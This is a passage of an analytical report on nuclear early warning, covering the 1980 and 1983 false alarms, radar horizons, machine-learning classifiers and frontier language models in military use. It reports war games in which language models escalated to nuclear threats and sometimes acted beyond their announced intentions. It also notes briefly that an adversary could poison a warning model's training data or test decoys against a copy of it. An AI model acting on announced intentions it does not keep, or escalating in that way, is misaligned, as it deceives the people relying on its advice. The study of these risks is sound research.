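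A well-known story about that day may be about a different alarm. Robert Gates, who later directed the CIA, wrote that a 3 a.m. call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, with news first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200. Forden places the November alarm shortly before 9 a.m., so the time of the call fits the next major alarm better.

That alarm began at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June 1980. The display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the American bombers and land-based missiles, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. NORAD constantly tested its communication lines by sending the command posts messages in the format of a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty chip in the device that assembled these messages was randomly replacing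 some of the zeros with 2s. The computers that analysed the sensor data had correctly detected no missiles. NORAD's staff could not see the error because no display showed them what their system was sending out.

SAC staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. SAC's duty controller still ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines, because he had instructions to do so on any indication of an attack. Within minutes, all the command posts had concluded that the data were wrong. No sensor had reported a launch, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the displays at different posts showed different attacks. At one point, a display showed 220 missiles as having already landed.

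Even so, the incident lasted more than half an hour. Podvig reconstructs it minute by minute in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). Ten minutes after calling a first conference, the Pentagon's duty officer called a second one at a higher level, although everyone was apparently convinced that the alarm was false. This set off further precautions, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred, and SAC sent the crews to their bombers again.

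Hart and Goldwater concluded that "in a real sense the total system worked properly", because people caught the machine's mistake before anyone took an irrevocable step. But Podvig argues that "having a human in the loop does not really guarantee anything", since the operators kept following their checklists and gave great weight to a display that their own sensor data contradicted. The record partly supports both views. Nobody came close to ordering a launch, but recognising a false alarm did not stop the procedures it had started. Podvig also points out that random 2s cannot explain some false readings, such as the 9,000 missiles that appeared briefly at one command post on 28 May.

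NORAD removed missile counts from the test messages and added checks on outgoing warnings. SAC told its duty officers to compare NORAD's reports with data directly from the sensors under most conditions. After the 1979 alarm, NORAD had also begun work on a separate $16 million test centre to keep simulations out of the live system. These changes dealt with the faults that had already occurred. The political scientist Scott Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, warns that the alarms could have gone worse if real Soviet missile tests had happened at the same time, because the sensors would have seemed to confirm part of the false attack.

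### Sunlight on clouds, 1983

On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported that the United States had launched several missiles. Its designers had tried to prevent such errors by aiming the satellites at the edge of the Earth, so that a rising missile would stand out against black space. American satellites pointed straight down at the Earth, where bright clouds and snow can resemble a rocket's flame. That night, the sun, a Soviet satellite and the American missile fields lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the sensor. The computer detected real bright spots above the missile fields but misclassified them as launches. Repeated observations could not have corrected the mistake quickly, because the reflection lasted as long as the alignment did.

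The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, judged the alarm false. He reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new satellites. Physics Today adds that ground radars, which would have picked up real missiles minutes later, showed nothing unusual. The computer sent such alarms up the chain automatically, and Petrov told his superiors that this one was false. Forden writes, incorrectly, that he refused to pass the alert on.

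Popular accounts often credit Petrov with preventing a nuclear war. That is probably too strong, since Soviet plans called for waiting to retaliate until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Even if the alarm had been believed, it would probably have led at most to the preliminary command, which launched nothing by itself. But that command would have made Soviet forces ready to carry out a launch order during one of the tensest years of the Cold War, and Petrov could not have known what his superiors would do.

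Programmers later rewrote the software to filter out such reflections, according to *Nuclear Near Miss* in Johnson's Russia List. Forden believes that the Soviet Union also put satellites into a different orbit to get a second view of the missile fields. A second satellite at another angle helps rule out sunlight, even with the same kind of sensor, because the reflection is visible from only one direction.

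### How far a ground radar can see

A ground radar cannot see through the Earth, so its distance from the target's path limits the warning it can give. For a radar at ground level, a line that just touches the Earth's surface reaches a target at height h at a distance of √(2Rh), where R is the Earth's radius. With R at 6,371 km, this becomes

distance in km ≈ 3.57 × √(target height in metres)

A missile at an altitude of 100 km comes into view of a ground-level radar at a distance of about 1,130 km. A cruise missile at 50 m appears at only 25 km, and at 250 metres per second it arrives about 100 seconds later. Placing the antenna on a 100-metre hill adds 36 km, which extends the warning to about four minutes. The atmosphere bends radio waves slightly downwards, which usually adds about 15 per cent to these distances, but hills and buildings can reduce them by much more.

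The horizon limits how far a ground radar can see, however powerful the radar is. Mostly Missile Defense's *Space Surveillance Sensors* (2012) gives the design range of PAVE PAWS, an American radar for detecting submarine-launched missiles, as 3,000 nautical miles (about 5,600 km) for a target with a radar cross-section of 10 square metres. But an intercontinental missile that peaks at 1,200 km is below the horizon for any ground radar more than about 4,000 km away. The United States therefore put radars in Greenland and England, which were much closer to the Soviet launch sites than its own territory was.

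Over-the-horizon radars detect objects beyond the horizon by bouncing signals off the upper atmosphere. By the late 1960s, American versions could detect a launch within five to seven minutes. But they locate objects much less precisely than line-of-sight radars. Infrared satellites avoid the horizon problem by observing from space.

### What a state needs

Missile warning requires at least one radar with a clear view of the likely attack routes. A state whose enemies could attack from several directions needs more than one. Each antenna covers only part of the sky, so the Thule radar site needed four search antennas to cover 160 degrees. To check the radars against a different physical signal, the state also needs infrared satellites, rockets to launch them, and ground stations to receive their data. Soviet satellites followed elongated orbits and could watch the American missile fields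 for only part of each circuit, so continuous coverage required several satellites and regular replacements.

The site can be as hard to obtain as the radar. The best location may be in another country, and a fixed radar is large, visible and easy to target. Its data must also arrive quickly enough to be useful. Thule sent its data to Colorado by two separate routes, a submarine cable and a radio link, and fishing trawlers did cut BMEWS cables.

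Power is another constraint. A single BMEWS tracking radar transmitted an average of 540 kilowatts and peaked at 10 megawatts during each pulse. Computers need less power but cannot tolerate interruptions. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditors, found that NORAD still urgently needed an uninterruptible power supply for its warning computers fifteen years after its command centre opened.

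Crews have to run the equipment day and night, maintain it and recognise when it is wrong. About 700 people did this work at Thule in its first year. The station cost roughly $425 million, and the Alaskan one $350 million, before adjusting for inflation.

Computing power is the easiest part to obtain. The radar station at Thule used two IBM mainframes to predict impact areas, and an ordinary laptop is now many thousands of times faster. Making the parts work together is harder. By 1981, NORAD's system had grown to 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions, and it was five years behind schedule. GAO blamed divided management and standard military computers that were unsuited to the job. A smaller state with one or two radars would need far less software, but it would also have fewer independent sensors with which to check an alarm.

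## Machine learning as decision support

Engineers dealt with the false alarm at Thule by building a new rule into the radar. With machine learning, they would have collected echoes from the moon and from missiles, labelled each one, and trained a model to tell them apart. Such a model can use patterns that no engineer would have thought of. In decision support, the model's output goes to a person, who decides what to do.

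### Written and learned rules

Suppose a satellite measures the brightness and acceleration of each hot spot, in arbitrary units. An engineer might write a rule that classifies a hot spot as a missile if its brightness is above 50 and its acceleration is above 20. This rule misses a dim missile with a brightness of 45 and an acceleration of 40. It also gives a false alarm for a jet aircraft with a brightness of 55 and an acceleration of 22.

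A learning program starts with arbitrary weights for the two measurements and adjusts them slightly after each mistake on the labelled examples. It might end up with this rule:

missile if brightness + 2 × acceleration > 110

The dim missile now scores 125 and the aircraft 99, so the program classifies both correctly. It has found a boundary that lets a strong reading on one measurement offset a weak reading on the other, which two separate cut-offs cannot do.

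A person can read a rule with two weights, but a large model has millions. Herbert Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, points out that engineers can in principle follow a conventional program from input to output. They can learn how a large model behaves only by testing it, and tests cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Once engineers freeze the weights, however, the same input will normally give the same output.

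Learned models are also harder to repair than conventional programs, in which an engineer can rewrite a faulty line. Engineers usually correct a learned model by adding examples and training it again, which can change its answers in other cases, so they have to repeat all the earlier tests.

Lin also stresses that machine learning is statistical and finds correlations rather than causes. If nearly all the launches in the training data came from known test sites, a model might learn to treat the location as evidence of a launch. It would then be less likely to recognise a missile launched from a forest road.

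### VRYAN: a warning model with hand-picked inputs

A Soviet program from the 1970s shows how much a warning model depends on the people who choose its inputs. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, built a computer model called VRYAN, from the Russian for "surprise nuclear missile attack". The US President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board later described it in a secret study. Specialists gave weights to about 40,000 pieces of military, political and economic data, and some 200 KGB employees kept them up to date. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's top decision-making body, received a report every month.

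VRYAN expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power, rather than calculating the probability of an attack. KGB analysts assumed that the United States might strike first if it gained decisive superiority, so they treated a low score as a warning. They considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. Below 40, the KGB and the military would tell the political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984, the score had fallen to 45.

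The exact formula is not public, but a simple weighted average with invented figures shows how the choice of weights could have determined the result. Suppose the Soviet Union had 90 per cent of American strength in troops and heavy industry, but only 20 per cent in electronics and finance. If both groups counted equally, the score would be 55. Giving troops and industry four-fifths of the weight would raise it to 76, which is comfortably safe, while giving them one-fifth would lower it to 34, which is an emergency.

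According to PFIAB, the KGB chose factors that Soviet experts believed had decided the Second World War. Industrial output matters in a war that lasts for years, but it is little help in predicting whether a president would risk nuclear retaliation. The model was also built on the assumption that superiority would tempt the United States to attack, so no data could prove that wrong.

PFIAB did not dismiss the low score as an error. American simulations suggested that after a surprise attack, Soviet forces could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads that their war plans required. That is still about 1,500 warheads, more than enough to deter almost any leader. VRYAN may have measured a real weakness but been a poor guide to American intentions. PFIAB found no evidence that the Politburo based contingency plans on the score, and could not establish how much the score influenced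 its members' thinking.

A related spying operation, known as RYaN, had a different problem with its inputs. According to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, its catalogue grew to 292 signs of a coming attack, including activity in the White House parking lot. Soviet officers abroad had to report alarming information even if they doubted it. Their reports then alarmed Moscow, which demanded more. In 1984, a senior KGB official worried about being deceived by the indicators. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, doubted that the Soviets could get their computer plans to work.

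A machine learning model would have learned its weights from data, but it would have needed past examples of surprise nuclear attacks, and there were none. Training it on the RYaN reports would have taught it to reproduce the Soviet leadership's fears.

### Systems in use and systems on order

Much less machine learning is publicly known to operate near nuclear command than the debate might suggest. Lin writes that nobody outside government knows how any particular country uses AI for a specific task in nuclear command and control. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that, at the Pentagon, nuclear applications were "taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

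The best-known fielded system is Pathfinder, which NORAD uses to combine data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The central task in this process, called data fusion, is to work out which reports from different sensors refer to the same object. Mishra and Reiner, relying on a 2021 press report, write that the data previously stayed in separate systems and that Pathfinder lets operators assess threats faster. Pathfinder helps people see what is in the sky and has no part in ordering a launch.

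The defence company Northrop Grumman, for example, developed a filter for false missile tracks for the US Space Force. Sodders reports in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that staff follow more than 6,500 possible missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. The model uses dozens of features, such as speed and altitude. In a trial on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, it could remove 80 per cent of the false ones without losing a real one.

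This would greatly reduce the workload, but operators would still see about 240 false tracks for every real one. It is also unclear how much the perfect record proves, because the announcement omits the number of real tracks. If the proportion was the same as in daily operations, the trial included only about 83. With that many, a filter that lost 3 per cent of real missiles would have about an 8 per cent chance of losing none.

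Accounts of what happens to a suspect track also differ. Sodders writes that the aim is to show operators fewer false events, but a Northrop manager told the defence news site C4ISRNET that the software would flag such a track and still show it to the operator. If the software hid a real missile, the operator could not correct the mistake, but a missile wrongly flagged as doubtful would still be on the screen. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations in early 2025, but it is unclear whether it did.

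Militaries also use machine learning to search images. The Pentagon's Project Maven uses it to analyse drone and satellite footage, and the same technique could help find mobile missile launchers. According to the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, commanders credit Maven with speeding up strikes, but many claims about the effectiveness of military AI remain untested. Finding a launcher among trees, decoys and ordinary lorries is harder than finding a building. If the technique succeeded, it could increase the pressure on the launchers' owner to "use it or lose it".

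Maintenance is a safer use of machine learning. A model trained on past equipment failures can help staff choose which parts to replace before they break. Lin considers an application less risky if people have time to review the output, can measure success clearly and can contain a failure. Predicting when a pump will fail meets these conditions much better than assessing a missile alarm does. Scharre and Depp also report that work continues on AI for the cybersecurity of nuclear command systems, where models can be used to look for unusual network activity.

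Other uses are still only proposals. In TWZ's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* (2025), Major General Ty Neuman of Air Force Global Strike Command suggests using AI to find the fastest and safest route for a message from the national leadership to the forces that would carry it out. Such a system would handle launch orders without deciding whether to launch, so a mistake could delay an order.

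The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) asked companies in September 2026 for software that would combine video, radar data, satellite images and classified reports on missile threats. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026) requires results within five seconds of the data's arrival, with confidence scores and a record of the data's sources. DIU also asked for direct links to automated command systems and for alerts that can support either human or automated workflows. The request does not mention nuclear launch, but it shows that the Pentagon wants software that does more than display information.

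### The limits set by US Strategic Command

US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, told Congress in 2025 that it would use AI to speed up human decisions. Mishra and Reiner quote its promise that AI "will remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The command also committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

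If a president asked for a way to carry out an instruction, General Anthony Cotton, who then led the command, wanted to come back with options in a few minutes rather than a couple of hours. He also wanted help with processing intelligence and tracking the status of his forces. He said the command would never have anything like the computer that nearly starts a nuclear war in the film *WarGames*.

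According to Salem's *STRATCOM*, Admiral Richard Correll, the commander in 2026, continues to include AI in modernising the nuclear forces. In GovCIO's *Stratcom Commander*, he emphasises protecting the integrity of the information behind operational decisions.

Lin objects that "in the loop" can mean very little. Suppose AI processes all the sensor data and gives the president a confident recommendation. A human still decides, but has no other information. The word "informing" in the American policy seems to require people earlier in the process, when officers assess the warning, but the policy does not specify how much they must be able to check for themselves. Neuman described a narrower job for humans in communications, mainly making sure that the data were correct.

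### Would it prevent a false alarm?

Supporters expect machine learning to reduce false alarms. Agahi suggests that it could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of past launches, or spot readings that point to a broken sensor. This is reasonable for the thousands of routine detections that operators sort through, but it is less clear that machine learning would have prevented the best-known false alarms. In June 1980, the sensors were working, but a faulty chip corrupted the outgoing messages, an error that a simple written rule could have caught. A model could have learned to recognise the sunlit clouds that triggered the Soviet false alarm in 1983, but only from earlier examples, and there were probably few because the satellites were new.

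The second benefit is time. In a debate reported in Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, the former Pentagon official Sarah Mineiro argued that every minute spent working out what is happening leaves a minute less for deciding what to do. When there are only minutes to decide, even a small saving could be valuable. But software can only shorten the work that follows a detection, and earlier detection depends on sensors. PFIAB estimated that Soviet radars gave about 13 minutes' warning of American intercontinental missiles, and that over-the-horizon radars and satellites raised this to about 30.

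Paul Scharre, arguing the other side, asked, "What is the training data set that we would use for nuclear war?" Warning systems have recorded many missile tests, space launches and conventional attacks, but never a large nuclear attack, which might involve jamming, unfamiliar decoys and hundreds of missiles at once. Engineers can simulate these conditions, but the model then learns what its designers expect an attack to look like. Scharre concluded that AI cannot adapt to new situations. That is too sweeping for today's general-purpose models, but it is a serious concern for a narrow classifier trained only on peacetime data.

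Bad inputs are another danger. Lin argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack of November 1979 for a real one. This is true of a system that read only the data behind the displays. But officers cancelled the alert after checking the satellites and radars directly, and a model connected to the same raw data would also have detected no missiles.

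An enemy could also corrupt the inputs. It might add false examples to the training data, or design a decoy that the model misclassifies. With a copy of the model, it could test thousands of decoy designs on a computer before building one. The defenders might not notice the weakness, because they can't read the model's decision boundary either.

People who are meant to catch these errors often trust a computer's answer too readily, a tendency known as automation bias. Suppose a model is wrong in 1 case out of 100, and an officer who checks its answers catches nine out of ten mistakes. If the officer checks every answer, 1 case in 1,000 ends in an error. If the officer checks only one answer in ten, the rate rises to about 9 in 1,000, compared with 10 in 1,000 with no officer. Scharre warns that a good peacetime record could encourage people to accept a model's answers without checking them.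 PFIAB suspected a similar tendency among Soviet leaders, most of whom had trained as engineers and may have found VRYAN's numbers especially convincing.

These arguments support using machine learning to sort routine data, provided officers can still see the original sensor readings. They are also strong arguments against making its output the only evidence of an attack.

### What a state needs

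The software can be cheap if the sensors already exist. The false-track project had a budget of $5.4 million, but it used satellites and operating records that the United States already had. A state starting from nothing would need to build up both.

| Part | Can money buy it? | Can an ally supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Archive of sensor recordings | Commercial satellite images, yes; missile-warning data, mostly no | Yes, if the ally has warning radars or satellites |
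| Correct labels for the recordings | Partly, by paying analysts | Partly, because labels for one sensor may not suit another |
| Processors and storage | Yes | Yes |
| Engineers who know both the software and the sensors | Partly | Yes, by training or lending staff |
| Testing | Trials and simulations, yes | Launch data and test methods, yes; examples of a real nuclear attack, no |

This kind of work takes little computing power. A laptop can train a simple classifier on 100,000 tracks with a few dozen measurements each. Even the DIU's much more ambitious system would normally receive only 20 to 30 megabytes of data a minute, or about 13 terabytes a year, which fits on one large hard drive.

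Labels take longer to collect because someone has to establish what each recording shows, and real launches are rare. The Space Force figures imply only about five real missile events a month, even with worldwide coverage. A state with one or two radars would see far fewer and might have to rely on tests of its own missiles, which may not resemble an enemy's.

Skilled people are scarce even in the United States, where Strategic Command told Congress that it needed data scientists with AI expertise. A weaker state could hire engineers or borrow them from an ally, but it would have to let them see some of its most secret systems.

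An ally could spare the recipient much of this work by supplying a finished model. But the recipient would still need its own data to test whether the model worked with its sensors, and could not easily discover a deliberate flaw. The ally would also know better than anyone how to fool the model.

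## Frontier language models in military and nuclear settings

A model that filters missile tracks does one job, while a frontier language model can attempt almost any task described in words. This range makes frontier models attractive to military staffs but also hard to test, since nobody can list everything users will ask.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes the text so far and calculates a score for every token that could come next. A formula turns the scores into probabilities:

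probability of a token = e^(score/T) ÷ the sum of e^(score/T) over all tokens

The "temperature", T, sets how random the choice is. Software then draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete.

Suppose a user asks why a missile brigade has left its base, and the model gives "exercise" a score of 2, "attack" a score of 1 and "repairs" a score of 0. At a temperature (T) of 1, the probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent, so about one answer in four would start with "attack", even though the facts about the brigade are the same each time. With T at 0.5, the probability of "exercise" rises to 87 per cent.

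Developers first train a frontier language model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text, then reward it for answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. Its answers about a nuclear crisis therefore draw on histories, strategy books, news reports and novels, as well as any documents the user supplies. Recent models also write out steps of reasoning before they answer, which makes them much better at hard problems.

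### How an agent acts

An agent is a language model connected to software that can carry out the commands it writes. The developer gives it a goal and a list of tools, such as searching a database, running a program or sending a message. When the model produces a command in the agreed format, ordinary software executes it and adds the result to the text the model is processing. The model then produces the next command, and the cycle can continue for hours. An agent asked to report on activity at a missile base might search an image archive, run a program that counts vehicles, and write up the result.

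What an agent can do depends on its tools and permissions. It could fire a missile only if somebody gave it a tool connected to the launch circuit, or if it hacked into a system nobody meant it to reach.

The older machines in the launch chain work quite differently:

| | Retaliation switch | Radar tracker | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A few yes-or-no conditions | Strength and timing of echoes | Text, and often images |
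| Output | A launch order or nothing | Position, speed and impact point | Text, or a command to a tool |
| Same input twice | Same output | Same output | Often a different output |
| How engineers check it | Go through every combination | Compare its tracks with known flight paths | Sample its answers to many prompts |

A language model could write the code for either of the other two. Once engineers had installed and tested that code, it would run without the model.

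### What it could do near nuclear command

Summarising is the most obvious use. A model can reduce thousands of pages of intelligence to one page in minutes, but it may leave out an important report or add a detail that none of the reports contain. It can also draft military options, including variations that tired staff would not have time to write. It can play the enemy leader in an exercise. Programmers can use it to write and check software for communications, maintenance or missile tracking.

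A frontier language model cannot replace the physical parts of a nuclear command system. It can judge whether an attack is under way only from what sensors have already reported. If the attack has cut the cables and destroyed the transmitters, the model's output will not reach a launcher. The model also has no authority to order a launch. It could write a correctly worded launch order, but a crew that checks authentication codes would reject the order unless somebody had given the model those codes.

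### Military use in 2025 and 2026

The best-documented use is American and fairly ordinary. In December 2025 the US Department of Defense announced GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give more than 3 million military personnel, civilian employees and contractors access to commercial models. The first was Google's Gemini, according to *Perilous Surrender* (Kampmark, 2026), a hostile opinion column that calls the rollout "cognitive surrender". The platform is not a nuclear system, but it allows model-generated text to enter reports almost anywhere in the department.

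In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the military began planning to act. The report was false, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN from unnamed sources in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026) reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest. Officials found the mistake shortly before the planned operation, according to Mehta (2026) in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*.

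"Almost started a war" is an overstatement, because navies can stop a ship without causing a war. But the case closely matches Shanahan's warning about an analyst outside the nuclear system whose chatbot draft is passed up to superiors. The operation's planners were working from a finished intelligence report, and that format made the chatbot's guess seem more reliable than it was.

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) covers a September 2026 hearing in Washington at which critics argued that people may be unable to check AI-assisted targets fast enough. None of these reports describes a language model as part of the chain that orders a nuclear launch.

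### The simulated crises of 2026

Much of the public alarm about language models and nuclear weapons comes from war games. In the best-known one, reported in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total.

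On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. Both sides moved at once. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only verbal descriptions of the actions, but the program assigned each one a hidden value of up to 1,000. Nuclear threats and alerts began at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450.

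At least one side reached 450 or higher in 95 per cent of the games, or 20 out of 21. The models differed considerably:

| Model | Wins against the other models | Games at 450 or above | Games at 850 or above (strategic threats) | Games reaching all-out war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8 of 12 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4 of 12 | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6 of 12 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

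Claude usually did what it had announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than announced once nuclear weapons were involved. Gemini was erratic and did what it had announced only half the time. GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most with the situation. Without a deadline, it reached 450 in only 17 per cent of games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it reached 450 in every game and won three-quarters of them. Testing a model only in relaxed conditions could therefore be very misleading about how it would respond under pressure.

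Threats seldom worked. The opponent de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

### How much the rules explain

Payne's 95 per cent figure counts every action valued at 450 or more, including a strategic nuclear threat (850) and a "final nuclear warning" (950), neither of which involves a detonation. In one passage that Payne quotes, Claude's stated reason for choosing such a threat was that it meant "staying below actual nuclear use". Some games could therefore have counted as nuclear use because of a threat alone.

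The scoring also favoured escalation. On each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. A cautious player would usually lose, whatever its reasons for caution. The game ended in mutual destruction only if both sides chose all-out war on the same turn, so a side that launched everything first could win. A real nuclear power would retaliate with its surviving submarines or mobile missiles, making such an attack a disaster for the attacker as well.

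Accidents pushed the results further towards escalation. The program had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing each nuclear-level action with one that was one to three steps more extreme. At 10 per cent, a player that took ten such actions would have a 65 per cent chance of at least one accident. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games. Three players reached all-out war, but only Gemini chose it. GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 in one game and 725 in another, and the accident rule raised both to 1,000, the value for all-out war. Payne reports this plainly, but elsewhere in the paper lists GPT-5.2 among the models "willing to reach 1000".

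The critique is right about the headlines, but it doesn't invalidate the whole study. GPT-5.2 still chose 725, a campaign of several nuclear strikes, without the accident rule playing any part, and it described the strikes as "controlled" in its rationale. The change under deadlines is also too large for accidents alone to explain, although the deadline games used different scenarios, which may also have contributed.

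### Earlier and later tests

Rivera and colleagues started this line of research in 2024 with an experiment in which five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, acted as military and foreign-policy decision-makers for their nations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that all five escalated at the start and that most of them occasionally produced violent or nuclear actions. These results are now dated, because developers have replaced the models several times since.

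A different study design can nearly eliminate the escalation. In Payne's earlier study, *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models facing geopolitical dilemmas could negotiate, match the other side or escalate. They escalated once in more than 700 decisions.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to repeating the earlier studies on newer models, and it is much larger than either. It gave eight American and Chinese models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation. In the escalation scenarios, the model advised a real nuclear state and chose one of five options: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. The researchers varied the states and wording across the full set of scenarios to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times.

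Every model chose to use nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 per cent of its escalation answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were far more common. Threats and use together made up 8 per cent of answers from Baidu's ERNIE, the lowest share, and 23 per cent from the Chinese model GLM, the highest.

The answers also depended heavily on which country the model was advising. In otherwise identical situations, the average share of nuclear options across models was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. The models may be repeating what their training text contains about each state, and some differences may reflect real doctrine, since Pakistan does threaten early nuclear use. The figures do not predict what North Korea would do. An American officer who used a model to play North Korea in a war game would meet nuclear threats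 more often than one who used it to play India, and might mistake the pattern for insight into the regime.

The models' answers also varied when prompts were repeated. A model's five runs all agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and on 24 per cent they included both nuclear and non-nuclear choices. Fairly strong preferences can still produce this little agreement, since a model that picked its favourite option 85 per cent of the time would give five identical answers only about 44 per cent of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models on escalation, but it also chose nuclear use most often.

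Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers, so their results cannot show whether the models are more aggressive than officials would be. A multiple-choice question also leaves out much of what diplomats do, such as sending a private message or asking for more information. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of escalation prompts, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers.

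These experiments show how models play a role when researchers set the rules, timing and available moves. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues connected a model to a warning sensor or a weapon, so their results are not evidence of how any fielded launch system behaves. Some news stories and posts have nonetheless treated them as such.

### Influence through advice

Slovic and Lin argue that AI can change a leader's choice by changing the information and options the leader sees, even if everything it supplies is true. In one of their examples, an AI system correctly detects mobile missile launchers on the move, and the danger comes from a worried official interpreting the movement as possible preparation.

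Slovic and Lin's main evidence is a survey experiment in which nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war against Iran that a nuclear strike could end. Among those told the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent preferred it, compared with 27.6 per cent of those told it would kill 2 million. Slovic and Lin attribute this small difference to "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of victims.

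The researchers then showed people both strikes side by side. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one strike or the other rose to 40 per cent. The larger strike had made the smaller one look moderate, even though nobody had received false information.

A model that drafts options can produce a longer list in seconds, and an extreme option may make a less extreme but still terrible one seem reasonable. Jensen and colleagues similarly worry that tools which suggest nuclear threats so readily could make such threats seem normal. *Devil on the Shoulder* (2026), a paper for a British conference, goes further and argues that AI decision support may systematically push leaders towards aggression by speeding up decisions to use force.

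The argument has gaps. The survey tested members of the public, not presidents or generals, and it involved no AI. Human staffs have always chosen which options to present. A model could also discourage a leader from striking by describing the long-term consequences or adding a diplomatic option the staff had forgotten. Still, the false report about the Chinese ship shows that a model's mistake can reach people who plan military operations. The claim that advice could contribute to a nuclear war is therefore better supported than the claim that a language model will soon take over the launch decision, and it applies even to a state that never automates that decision.

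As precautions, officers can label model-generated text, keep the original documents attached, and ask the model the same question several times. Repeating the question will expose advice that changes from one answer to the next, but it won't expose consistent errors. Someone still has to read the originals, which takes up time the model was supposed to save.

### What a sanctioned state can obtain

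A state can use a model nearly as good as a frontier model without training one itself. Developers of open-weight models publish the parameters, the internal numbers set by training, and anyone can download and run them. Because the developer cannot see what users ask or switch the model off, an open-weight model suits a military far better than a closed model, which runs on the developer's own computers.

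Epoch AI, a research group, calculates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its index of many tests.

Other estimates are longer. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so scores on them may overstate its ability. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of 6 to 18 months. Even a year's delay would make little difference to a military that has no such tool today for translating, summarising and writing routine software.

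Hardware is a bigger obstacle than the download. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that its developer Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. The memory it needs follows from the number of bits that store each parameter:

memory in bytes = parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

At 16 bits each, the parameters fill 5.6 terabytes. Compressing them to 4 bits reduces this to 1.4 terabytes, usually with some loss of quality. The compressed model needs at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, a common size a few years ago. In practice an operator would use three servers with eight chips each, which leaves room for the text the model is working on. Together, the servers draw roughly 30 kilowatts, compared with the 540 kilowatts that a single BMEWS tracking radar transmitted on average.

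A cheaper option is to run the compressed model on an ordinary server with 2 terabytes of standard memory, though it will produce text much more slowly. Another is to use a smaller model with 30 billion parameters, which needs only 15 gigabytes at 4 bits and can run on a good gaming computer. It would be noticeably worse at difficult analysis but adequate for translation and simple code.

Sanctions and export controls make advanced chips more expensive and harder to get. They are much more likely to stop a state from training a frontier model, which takes many thousands of chips, than from running a downloaded one, which takes a few dozen. A state can use a front company to smuggle in a few dozen chips or rent computers abroad. Renting is a poor choice for secret nuclear work, because the foreign owner may be able to copy the data or cut off access in a crisis.

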